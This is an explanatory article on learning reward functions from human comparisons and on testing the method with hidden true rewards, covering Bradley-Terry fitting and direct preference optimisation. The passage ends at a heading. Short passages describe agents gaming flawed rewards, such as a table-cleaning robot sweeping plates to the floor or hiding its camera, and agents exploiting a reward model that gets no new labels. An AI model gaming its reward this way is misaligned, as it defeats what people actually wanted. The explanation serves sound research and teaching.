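# Learning a reward function from human preferences, and testing the method on tasks whose reward is known

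## Background: tasks without a written reward, and why to test on tasks that have one

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a computer program on a task when nobody can write a formula for success. People watch pairs of the program's attempts and pick the better one in each pair. A second program, usually a neural network, learns to predict those choices by scoring the first program's behavior, and the first program trains to get the highest score it can. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and AI companies now use it to train language models. To test the method, researchers mostly use tasks that do have a formula for success. They withhold the formula during training and use it afterwards to measure how well the program did.

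### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts) learns by trial and error. It starts in some state of its environment and takes an action, which leads to a new state, where it acts again. The standard formal version is the Markov decision process, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes in five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

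The *reward function* assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. The sum of those numbers over a stretch of behaviour is the *return*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Take an imaginary robot that carries parcels through a house full of vases. Its state is the position of everything in the house, and its actions are movements of its wheels and arm. It earns 2 for each parcel it delivers and loses 1 for each vase it breaks. If $d_t$ is the number of deliveries at step $t$ and $b_t$ the number of breakages, the reward at that step is

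$$r_t = 2d_t - b_t$$

With no discounting, a run with five deliveries and three broken vases has a return of 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. A more careful run with four deliveries and no broken vases is better, with a return of 8. A run with seven deliveries and three broken vases is better than both, with a return of 11. This reward function makes one delivery worth two vases, so an agent that maximises it will drive through a vase whenever that gains it one more delivery. The owner of the vases may think this trade-off absurd, but the agent has only the reward function to guide it.

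### Why some tasks have no written reward

The parcel robot's reward was easy to write because a program can count parcels and vases. Rewards for most household jobs are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for either has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles.

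A first attempt at training a robot to clean a table might reward it for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the tabletop. The robot can get that reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor. If we add a penalty for broken plates, it can still get the reward by stacking dirty plates in the clean cupboard or turning the camera to the wall. A reward for cooking an egg is no easier to write, because a cook can see when an egg is done but would struggle to say which pixels show it. We can always write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the agent will often optimise that reward without doing what people wanted.

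One way around this is to show the agent what to do. Imitation learning copies a demonstrator's actions directly, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain them. Both need somebody who can perform the task, or at least steer the robot through it. That rules out robots with many joints and a body unlike a human's. It also rules out the swarms of small robots that motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), where the desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm. An expert can neither say what reward a single robot in the swarm should get nor demonstrate its part, but can still watch two attempts and say which was better.

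People can often judge a task they cannot do well themselves, as a football fan can tell good play from bad without being able to play. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert makes the same claim about text. He says it is "far easier to judge than to generate", and that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it. A 2018 experiment described by Zhang and colleagues offers some support. Human trainers watched a system called Deep TAMER and scored its actions, and the system learned from those scores. The trainers also did the task themselves, and the finished agent outperformed them, so their own skill did not limit the agent's. However, they scored single actions, so the experiment does not show how well people compare longer stretches of behaviour.

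Judging behavior can still be difficult. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short excerpts from Qbert, one of the video games they used, confused the people judging them.

### From ranked robots to language models

Researchers were learning rewards from human judgement before they applied the idea to language models. Lambert traces this work back to 2008 and TAMER, the predecessor of Deep TAMER. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions one at a time. Methods that learn from *comparisons* developed over the next few years, and APRIL is an early example. The robot performs a run, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The algorithm then updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses it to pick the next policy to try.

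That model was about as simple as a model can be. Akrour and colleagues described each run by a list of features $\mathbf{u}$, the fractions of time that the robot spent in various kinds of situation, and scored it with a weighted sum:

$$J(\mathbf{u}) = \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots$$

The method looked for weights $\mathbf{w}$ that scored each preferred run above the other run in its comparison by a fixed margin, while keeping the weights small and penalizing any comparison that did not fit. On two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, it needed about fifteen rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert's demonstration.

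In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short snippets instead of whole runs, reasoning that people find snippets more manageable. Their expert compared two snippets that began from the same state. From the answers, their algorithm inferred the expert's preferred policy directly, as a function of features of the state, without learning a reward function.

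Such methods depend entirely on their list of features. If nothing in the list registers a vase, no choice of weights can express that breaking one is bad. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in both lines of work as hand-coded. This is slightly inaccurate for APRIL, whose features came from an algorithm that clustered the robot's own sensor and motor readings. Still, a weighted sum of a modest list of features could not scale to judging a video game from its screen.

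Their 2017 paper, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. It also set the pattern and much of the vocabulary for what followed. A *clip* is a short segment of the agent's behaviour, one or two seconds of video in their experiments. A *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two clips is better, and the person is a *labeller*. The *reward model* is the network fitted to those judgements, and it takes the place of a written reward function. Three processes run side by side:

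1. The agent acts in its environment and adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the model currently predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a labeller.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new predictions go back to the agent.

The reward model reduces the amount of feedback people have to give. An agent of this kind may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate in full. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the model supplied the reward for the rest. This creates a risk, because the agent spends nearly all its training on rewards that no person has checked.

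Researchers began applying the same method to language models in 2019. The prompt replaces the state and the response replaces the action, so the policy is the model's distribution over possible responses. Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt. According to Lambert, the method was attractive because what people want from a language model is mostly implicit. They want it to follow their intent and be helpful without doing harm, but the first stage of training only teaches it to predict the next piece of text.

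Learned rewards are no longer the only option. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of reward: human preferences, the judgements of another AI model, and automatic checkers such as unit tests for code or answer-checkers for mathematics. The checkers cover only what a program can verify, and one that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

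### Why learn a reward that somebody already has

The method is meant for tasks without a reward function, yet most of the experiments in the papers use tasks that have one. The parcel robot's reward, for example, fits on one line. Why pay labellers to compare clips of the robot, fit a network to their answers and train the robot on the network's predictions, when it could be trained on that one line?

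Testing on a task with a known reward shows whether the method can be trusted, because the agent can be scored against that reward. In practical use, there would be no reason to learn a reward that is already known. VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* describes the usual procedure, which is to take an existing benchmark, remove its rewards, train an agent on human feedback alone, and then score the agent with the original reward function. The article also calls this procedure problematic, and the choice of benchmark does matter a good deal. The hidden reward function is the *true reward*, and a task that comes with one is a *test task*.

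Suppose the reward model for the parcel robot has learned to give 2 per parcel delivered but no penalty for broken vases. The agent trained on it delivers nine parcels in a run and breaks eight vases. The reward model gives this run a return of 18, but the true reward, which subtracts 1 per broken vase, gives 10. Another agent, trained directly on the true reward, delivers eight parcels and breaks one vase, for a true return of 15. The experimenter can now tell that something went wrong with the first agent and that it lowered the return by 5. Someone watching videos of the first robot would probably notice the broken vases, but could not measure the loss and might miss a subtler fault.

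The early papers already worked this way. In the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, the learner received no reward information, and the benchmark's reward was used only to evaluate the learned policy. In the cancer problem of Akrour and colleagues, a program replaced the expert and chose whichever treatment left the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The same sum was then used to evaluate the learned treatment. A program that answers comparisons using the true reward is called a *synthetic labeller*. It is fast and costs almost nothing, whereas relying on real people makes quick evaluation of new algorithms impractical, as Lee, Smith and colleagues argue in presenting the B-Pref benchmark. They add that a simulated person with perfect preferences is unrealistic.

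Christiano and colleagues precisely define the test with a known reward, which they call *quantitative* evaluation. A labeller's preferences are *generated by* a reward function $r$ if the labeller always prefers the clip with the higher total reward under $r$. Suppose one clip of the parcel robot shows two deliveries and a broken vase, for a total of 3, and another shows a single clean delivery, for a total of 2. A labeller whose preferences are generated by the true reward will choose the first. If all the choices follow this rule, an agent that learns from them should earn a high return under $r$, ideally close to what it would have earned by training on $r$ directly.

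The score on the true reward measures how well the agent learned from the labeller only if the labeller's choices follow that reward. A labeller who cannot bear to see a vase broken will choose the clip where it stays intact, even if the other clip earns more reward. An agent that learns this labeller's preferences perfectly may still score badly, because those preferences differ from the true reward. A synthetic labeller avoids this problem because it always chooses the clip with the higher true reward. With human labellers, the experimenter has to explain the task well enough that their choices follow the hidden reward.

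When a task has no reward function, researchers can evaluate an agent only qualitatively. They state a goal in ordinary language, a person judges how well the agent's behaviour meets it, and they provide videos with the paper so that readers can judge too. Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks with hidden rewards, where their agents often did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. They then used the same settings to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to label.

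The videos are persuasive evidence that the agent can do a backflip. They are weaker evidence of how well it does one, because there is no best possible backflip score to measure the result against and because the researchers themselves supplied the comparisons used to train it. In the same experiments, they trained an agent in a driving game to keep level with other cars. They report that it did so for a substantial part of each run, but that changes in the background disrupted this behavior. If the task had a true reward, they could have measured how many points the agent lost as a result.

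## Collecting comparisons from people

The method is a loop in which the agent acts, a labeller compares clips, and the reward model trains on the answers and passes new rewards back to the agent. Christiano and colleagues kept the agent training while the labellers worked. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead alternated between training the agent for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model and training the reward model on the new comparisons, repeating this cycle 500 times. In the runs with human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours, or once every twelve cycles. Agent experience is much easier to get than labellers' time, so most of the decisions in setting up the loop concern how to use that time.

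### What to show the labeller

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used clips that lasted 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. They tried to choose the shortest clips for which the time to judge grew roughly linearly with length. Shorter clips would have saved little time, because people still needed a while to work out what was happening in them.

They also found that a comparison of longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame, probably because each comparison gets only one answer, however long the clips are. If the parcel robot delivers a parcel and breaks a vase in the same ten seconds, and the labeller prefers the other clip, the model has to infer which event was the reason. But on the simulated robots, it would have taken many more comparisons of single frames to match the results from clips. Akrour and colleagues had asked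 people about whole runs. The 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as theirs, using less than ten times as much human time.

Two clips from an agent's recent behaviour usually start in different situations. One may start with the robot beside a parcel and the other with it stuck behind a sofa. The contractors in 2017 therefore had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip, and to ignore how many lives a player had left or what level it had reached. Contractors labelling Atari games also had to play the game for five minutes first, since a short clip of an unfamiliar game can be hard to follow.

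This problem doesn't arise with language models, because both responses answer the same prompt. In a conversation, people normally compare responses only at the last turn. If they compare them at every turn, the conversation continues from the one they choose. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the responses should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently. The model can learn from the choice even if both responses are wrong.

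### Which answers to allow

In the 2017 study, labellers could choose either clip, call the two equal or click "can't tell". The database stored a choice as (1, 0) or (0, 1) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5). A tie trained the model to give the two clips similar total rewards. Pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the database, so they gave the model no information. In a pendulum-balancing task, the instructions warned labellers to expect many ties, because the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it was off the screen.

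Ties are useful in moderation. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games where points are rare, in many pairs neither clip contains any points, so a synthetic labeller marks them as equal. Ibarz and colleagues found that this left fewer informative labels and made the reward harder to learn. Clip length can also produce too many ties. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used clips of exactly 50 steps, but note that a fixed length does harm when the true reward is a constant penalty per step. All clips then have the same total, so a synthetic labeller cannot rank them.

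None of these answers expresses how much better one clip is. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn that the second gap is larger only if its training data happens to include comparisons with clips whose rewards lie in between. People who compare language model responses often record how strong their preference is. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and early work on Claude, Anthropic's language model, used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. According to Lambert, almost everyone then discards the strength and trains only on which response was chosen and which was rejected.

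### Why comparisons and not scores

Scores would supply that missing information, but people struggle to give them consistently. A labeller may give the robot's first clumsy delivery seven out of ten, then give an identical one four out of ten a week later, after watching the robot make three deliveries in a row. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than scores, especially on the simulated robots.

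In an ablation, the researchers replaced comparisons with scores and left the rest of the method unchanged. A synthetic labeller reported the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better even though the scores were perfect, probably because total rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to fit. On the Atari games, the researchers had limited the size of the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only their sign. Comparisons and scores gave noticeably different results on these games, but neither was consistently better.

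The scores in this experiment did not come from people. The experiment shows that even perfect scores can be hard to learn from, but the claim that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring rests on the researchers' experience. More recent evidence also favours comparisons, though it comes from AI judges. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares several robot reward models' judgements with human ratings on 1,000 test cases. The best small model had a rank correlation with people of 0.55 when it compared pairs and 0.42 when it scored single attempts, and every model tested did better on pairs.

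### Which pairs to ask about

If the parcel robot spends most of its first day spinning in the hall, both clips in most random pairs will show it spinning. It seems better to choose pairs whose labels will improve the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each model predict the labeller's choice, and sent the labeller the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

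They called choosing clips by model disagreement a crude approximation, and in their ablation it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement on Atari and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they picked clips at random. The technique remained in use, and in 2024 Metcalf and colleagues still relied on disagreement among three models. One possible weakness is that models can disagree either because the clips are unlike their training data or because the clips are about equally good. A person's answer helps in the first case but is close to random in the second.

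Two 2026 studies of language models also cast doubt on using uncertainty to choose comparisons. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection method took the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per round. It did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model was trained for harmlessness, random selection caused some runs to collapse and lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, while the selected pairs left performance almost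 unchanged.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models and compared several ways of choosing two responses for each prompt. The table gives the gains over the starting model from four of these methods, on scales from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Gain in a language model trained on the pairs | Gain in a reward model trained on the pairs |
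|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that language models did worse when trained on the most uncertain pairs than on random ones. Reward models did about equally well on both (the researchers count differences under 0.02 as noise). Pairing a response that looked good with one that looked bad worked much better. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the whole original dataset.

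Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but their method brought no improvement. This may be because all their responses came from the one model in training, while a pool of 30 models of very different ability contains much larger gaps. Both studies used AI judges, so we can't know from them whether a tired human labeller would also do better on the easier pairs. For a first attempt, random choice is the sensible default, and a more complicated rule is worth using only if it does better.

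### When to ask, and how to begin

The reward model needs labels early, or the agent will train on nonsense. It also needs them later, because a better agent gets into situations that no earlier clip showed. Christiano and colleagues therefore started with a batch of comparisons from an untrained agent and then asked less and less often. Ibarz and colleagues did much the same, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. After $T$ steps, their labelling rate was roughly proportional to

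$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

This halves the rate after 5 million steps and cuts it to one eleventh by the end, from about fifty comparisons per 100,000 steps to about five. The rate never reaches zero, because an agent can learn to exploit a reward model that no longer gets new labels.

Real labellers follow such schedules only loosely. In 2017, a hopping robot progressed irregularly because one contractor departed from the usual timetable. Companies that buy comparisons for language models wait longer. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers use the first batches largely to settle the instructions, and they expect to discard more of them than of later ones.

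A random agent is also a poor source of clips. In Montezuma's Revenge it almost never does anything worth preferring, so a labeller can't guide it by comparing its clips. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate demonstrations from an expert game tester, then used clips of its play for the first comparisons. In some runs, the system also paired each of these clips with one of the expert's and automatically labelled the expert's as better. The first 500 human comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 automatic labels.

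Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, it did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They also take less time to record than labels take to collect. At 15 steps a second, the recordings for each game lasted about 12 to 84 minutes, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour.

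Demonstrations from a mediocre player can make the agent worse, however. The expert was relatively poor at the driving game Enduro, and the agent did better there without the demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the best trick, tunneling behind the wall of bricks, and the automatic labels lowered the score. Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task, which comparisons were meant to make unnecessary. This is less of a problem for language models, because people can write sample answers. Developers commonly train a model on such answers before collecting comparisons of its responses.

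### What labels cost and who writes them

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people took 3 to 5 seconds on average to make a comparison, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of labelling. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each, compared with about \$25 for the computing.

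One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to learn more from each one. Metcalf and colleagues trained part of the reward model to predict what happens next in the environment, which it can learn from all of the agent's experience without any labels. In a simulated walking task with 50 synthetic labels, their agent earned 66% as much reward as one trained on the true reward, compared with 21% for the standard method, which needed 500 labels to reach 74%. The technique did not help in every case, and one version collapsed on two tasks with a robot arm.

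Comparisons of text are much more expensive, because labellers must read two whole answers and may need expert knowledge to judge them. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs \$1 to \$10 or more per prompt, and an AI preference less than one cent. He says that AI labels eventually became the default, though leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and AI data used for the latest models is unknown.

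An AI judge compares responses without access to the true reward, which a synthetic labeller uses. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, a large language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was marked as preferred. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. He also cites research in which the best results came from having people label the hard cases and AI label most of the rest.

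In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, people and language models agreed about as often or more often, and language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes, so their high agreement doesn't prove that their judgments are good.

Harder material produces less agreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Raters who flipped coins would agree on half the pairs, so researchers often report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

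$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.428$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation but 0.348 for reports on the arts, where judgments depend more on taste.

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions, which can be fixed. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images, raised the rate at which raters did not contradict each other from 0.63 to 0.75 by making its instructions clearer. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which collected 64,390 pairs of videos, held practice rounds until agreement stopped changing. It then mixed test pairs in with the real ones, about one in twenty, and discarded all the work of any rater who failed them.

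## Fitting the reward model

A set of comparisons contains clips and choices but no rewards, so to fit a reward model, researchers have to assume how a labeller's choice depends on reward. They can then search for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

### From rewards to choices

Most of this work relies on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each clip gets a predicted return, which is the sum of the reward model's outputs $\hat r$ over the steps of the clip:

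$$\hat R_A = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes by treating the choice as a matter of odds. The odds of choosing clip A over clip B are $e^{\hat R_A}$ to $e^{\hat R_B}$. The exponential keeps both numbers positive even when a return is negative. Dividing by their total turns the odds into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R_A}}{e^{\hat R_A} + e^{\hat R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_A - \hat R_B)}}$$

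The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in returns, written $\sigma(\hat R_A - \hat R_B)$, so the probability depends only on that difference. The probability that the labeller picks A is 0.5 if the returns are equal, 0.731 if A is ahead by 1, and 0.953 if A is ahead by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. They also note that a plain sum assumes the labeller doesn't care when something happens within the clip.

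The fitting procedure penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is $-\ln P(A \succ B)$, which is about 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1. Adding up the penalties over all comparisons gives the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

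Here $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ is the stored label, such as (1, 0) for a choice of A.

### One training step with the parcel robot

Suppose clip A shows the parcel robot delivering one parcel and breaking nothing, and clip B shows it delivering two parcels and breaking three vases. The true reward is 2 per parcel minus 1 per vase, so the true return is 2 for A and 1 for B. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. Suppose this labeller chooses A.

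The reward model in this example is a weighted sum of parcels and broken vases, with starting weights (1, 0). Broken vases have zero weight, so the model predicts returns of 1 for A and 2 for B. It gives the labeller's choice, A, a probability of $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$.

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If $\mathbf{u}_A$ and $\mathbf{u}_B$ are the counts of parcels and vases in each clip, the gradient is

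$$\nabla L = -(1 - P)(\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B) = -0.731 \times (-1, -3) = (0.731, 2.193)$$

The factor $1 - P$ makes the correction large when the model was confidently wrong and small when it was nearly right. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

$$(1, 0) - 0.1 \times (0.731, 2.193) \approx (0.927, -0.219)$$

| Clip | Parcels | Vases broken | True return | Predicted return before the step | Predicted return after the step |
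|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.927 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.196 |

The probability for A has risen from 0.269 to 0.433. A second step on the same comparison would raise it to 0.574, so the model's prediction would then match the labeller's choice.

The model now penalizes broken vases, but it also assigns less reward to each parcel, because the preferred clip had fewer parcels. Training on this comparison alone for long enough would make the weight on parcels negative. Correcting this requires other comparisons, such as one between two clips with no broken vases but different numbers of parcels. A neural network learns in the same way, except that it must also learn to recognize a vase from raw observations.

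### Making the fit work in practice

Christiano and colleagues added several things to this basic method. The first deals with careless answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller almost never makes a mistake when one clip is much better, but a real person sometimes clicks the wrong button however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random:

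$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(\hat R_A - \hat R_B) + 0.05$$

The adjustment keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. If the labeller mistakenly picks a clip whose predicted return is 10 lower than the other's, the loss without the adjustment is about 10, and training changes the weights sharply to fit the mistake. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3 and the weights hardly change.

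A network can also memorise the labels without learning what made one clip better. For each member of their ensemble, the researchers held out a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons and measured the loss on them. They penalised large weights and adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

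The researchers normalised each ensemble member's outputs before averaging them, because two members can make the same prediction for every comparison and still produce outputs with very different averages. They then gave the combined reward a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before passing it to the agent. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial comparisons before the agent started learning, because an agent that begins with an untrained reward model may develop bad behaviour that later training doesn't correct.

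### Reward models for language

For a language model, the reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a whole response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. Developers often build it from the language model that they are about to train. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, they add a layer on top that turns the network's final internal state into one number. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is the same as before:

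$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If labellers rank several responses, the Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to whole rankings.

A single number does not explain why one response is better, so some reward models from 2025 and 2026 are language models that write out their reasoning about one or more responses before giving a score or a choice. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match the human labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, the project whose experts compared research reports, used human preferences to learn grading criteria for each query. People can check a written assessment for errors, but it takes much longer to produce than a single number and may not reflect what determined the verdict.

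### Direct preference optimisation

The usual next step is to train the language model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Developers also penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

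$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their starting point was a known formula for the policy that maximises this objective:

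$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is expensive to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible response. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

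The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In the DPO paper's experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

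Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The rewards implied by these probabilities are $\ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.380$ and $\ln(0.269/0.5) = -0.620$. Both are 0.620 lower than the original rewards, but the gap between them is still 1.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this way of writing the reward can represent any set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, the basic method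 learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't collect new labels on the responses that the policy learns to give.

### What comparisons cannot determine

The implied rewards in the last example were all too low by the same amount, and no comparison could have revealed this. Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot reveal a constant error in the reward for each step. If the reward model adds 5 to every step, two ten-step clips both gain 50, so the predicted choice does not change.

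Adding a constant to the reward is harmless for a language model, since Rafailov and colleagues showed that two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same best policy. It is also harmless when every run has the same length. But it can do serious harm when the agent's behaviour affects how long a run lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step turns the penalty into a gain of 1, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. They suggest that this problem may be partly why researchers so often force all runs to have the same length.

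A comparison gives a labeller no way to say that both clips are terrible. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) make this point in favour of ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method takes one run from each rating class, ranks the runs by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between those ranks and the ratings. It matched or beat existing methods on simulated robots. But the loss depends only on the order of the runs, so adding a constant to the predicted reward at every step still doesn't change the loss when the runs are equally long.

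Comparisons may also leave the *scale* of the reward undetermined. If a labeller always chooses the clip with the higher return, doubling all the rewards changes none of the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling does change how often the labeller makes mistakes. The true returns of 2 and 1 in the worked example give A a 0.731 probability of being chosen, and returns of 4 and 2 would raise it to 0.881. An inconsistent labeller's choices therefore reveal more about the reward than a perfect labeller's. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that we can infer the scale from these mistakes only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. If we don't know how careless the labeller is, we can't tell large rewards and a careless labeller from small rewards and a careful one.

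Even a perfect labeller's comparisons may not determine the relative sizes of rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but changing the rewards' relative sizes can. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning $w$ or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if $w$ is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfect labeller who compares the outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss.

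In theory, noise solves this problem too, but it might take an enormous number of labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would prefer the safe result to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if $w$ is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. A realistic experiment would need comparisons between outcomes of more similar value to measure the difference.

### Potential shaping

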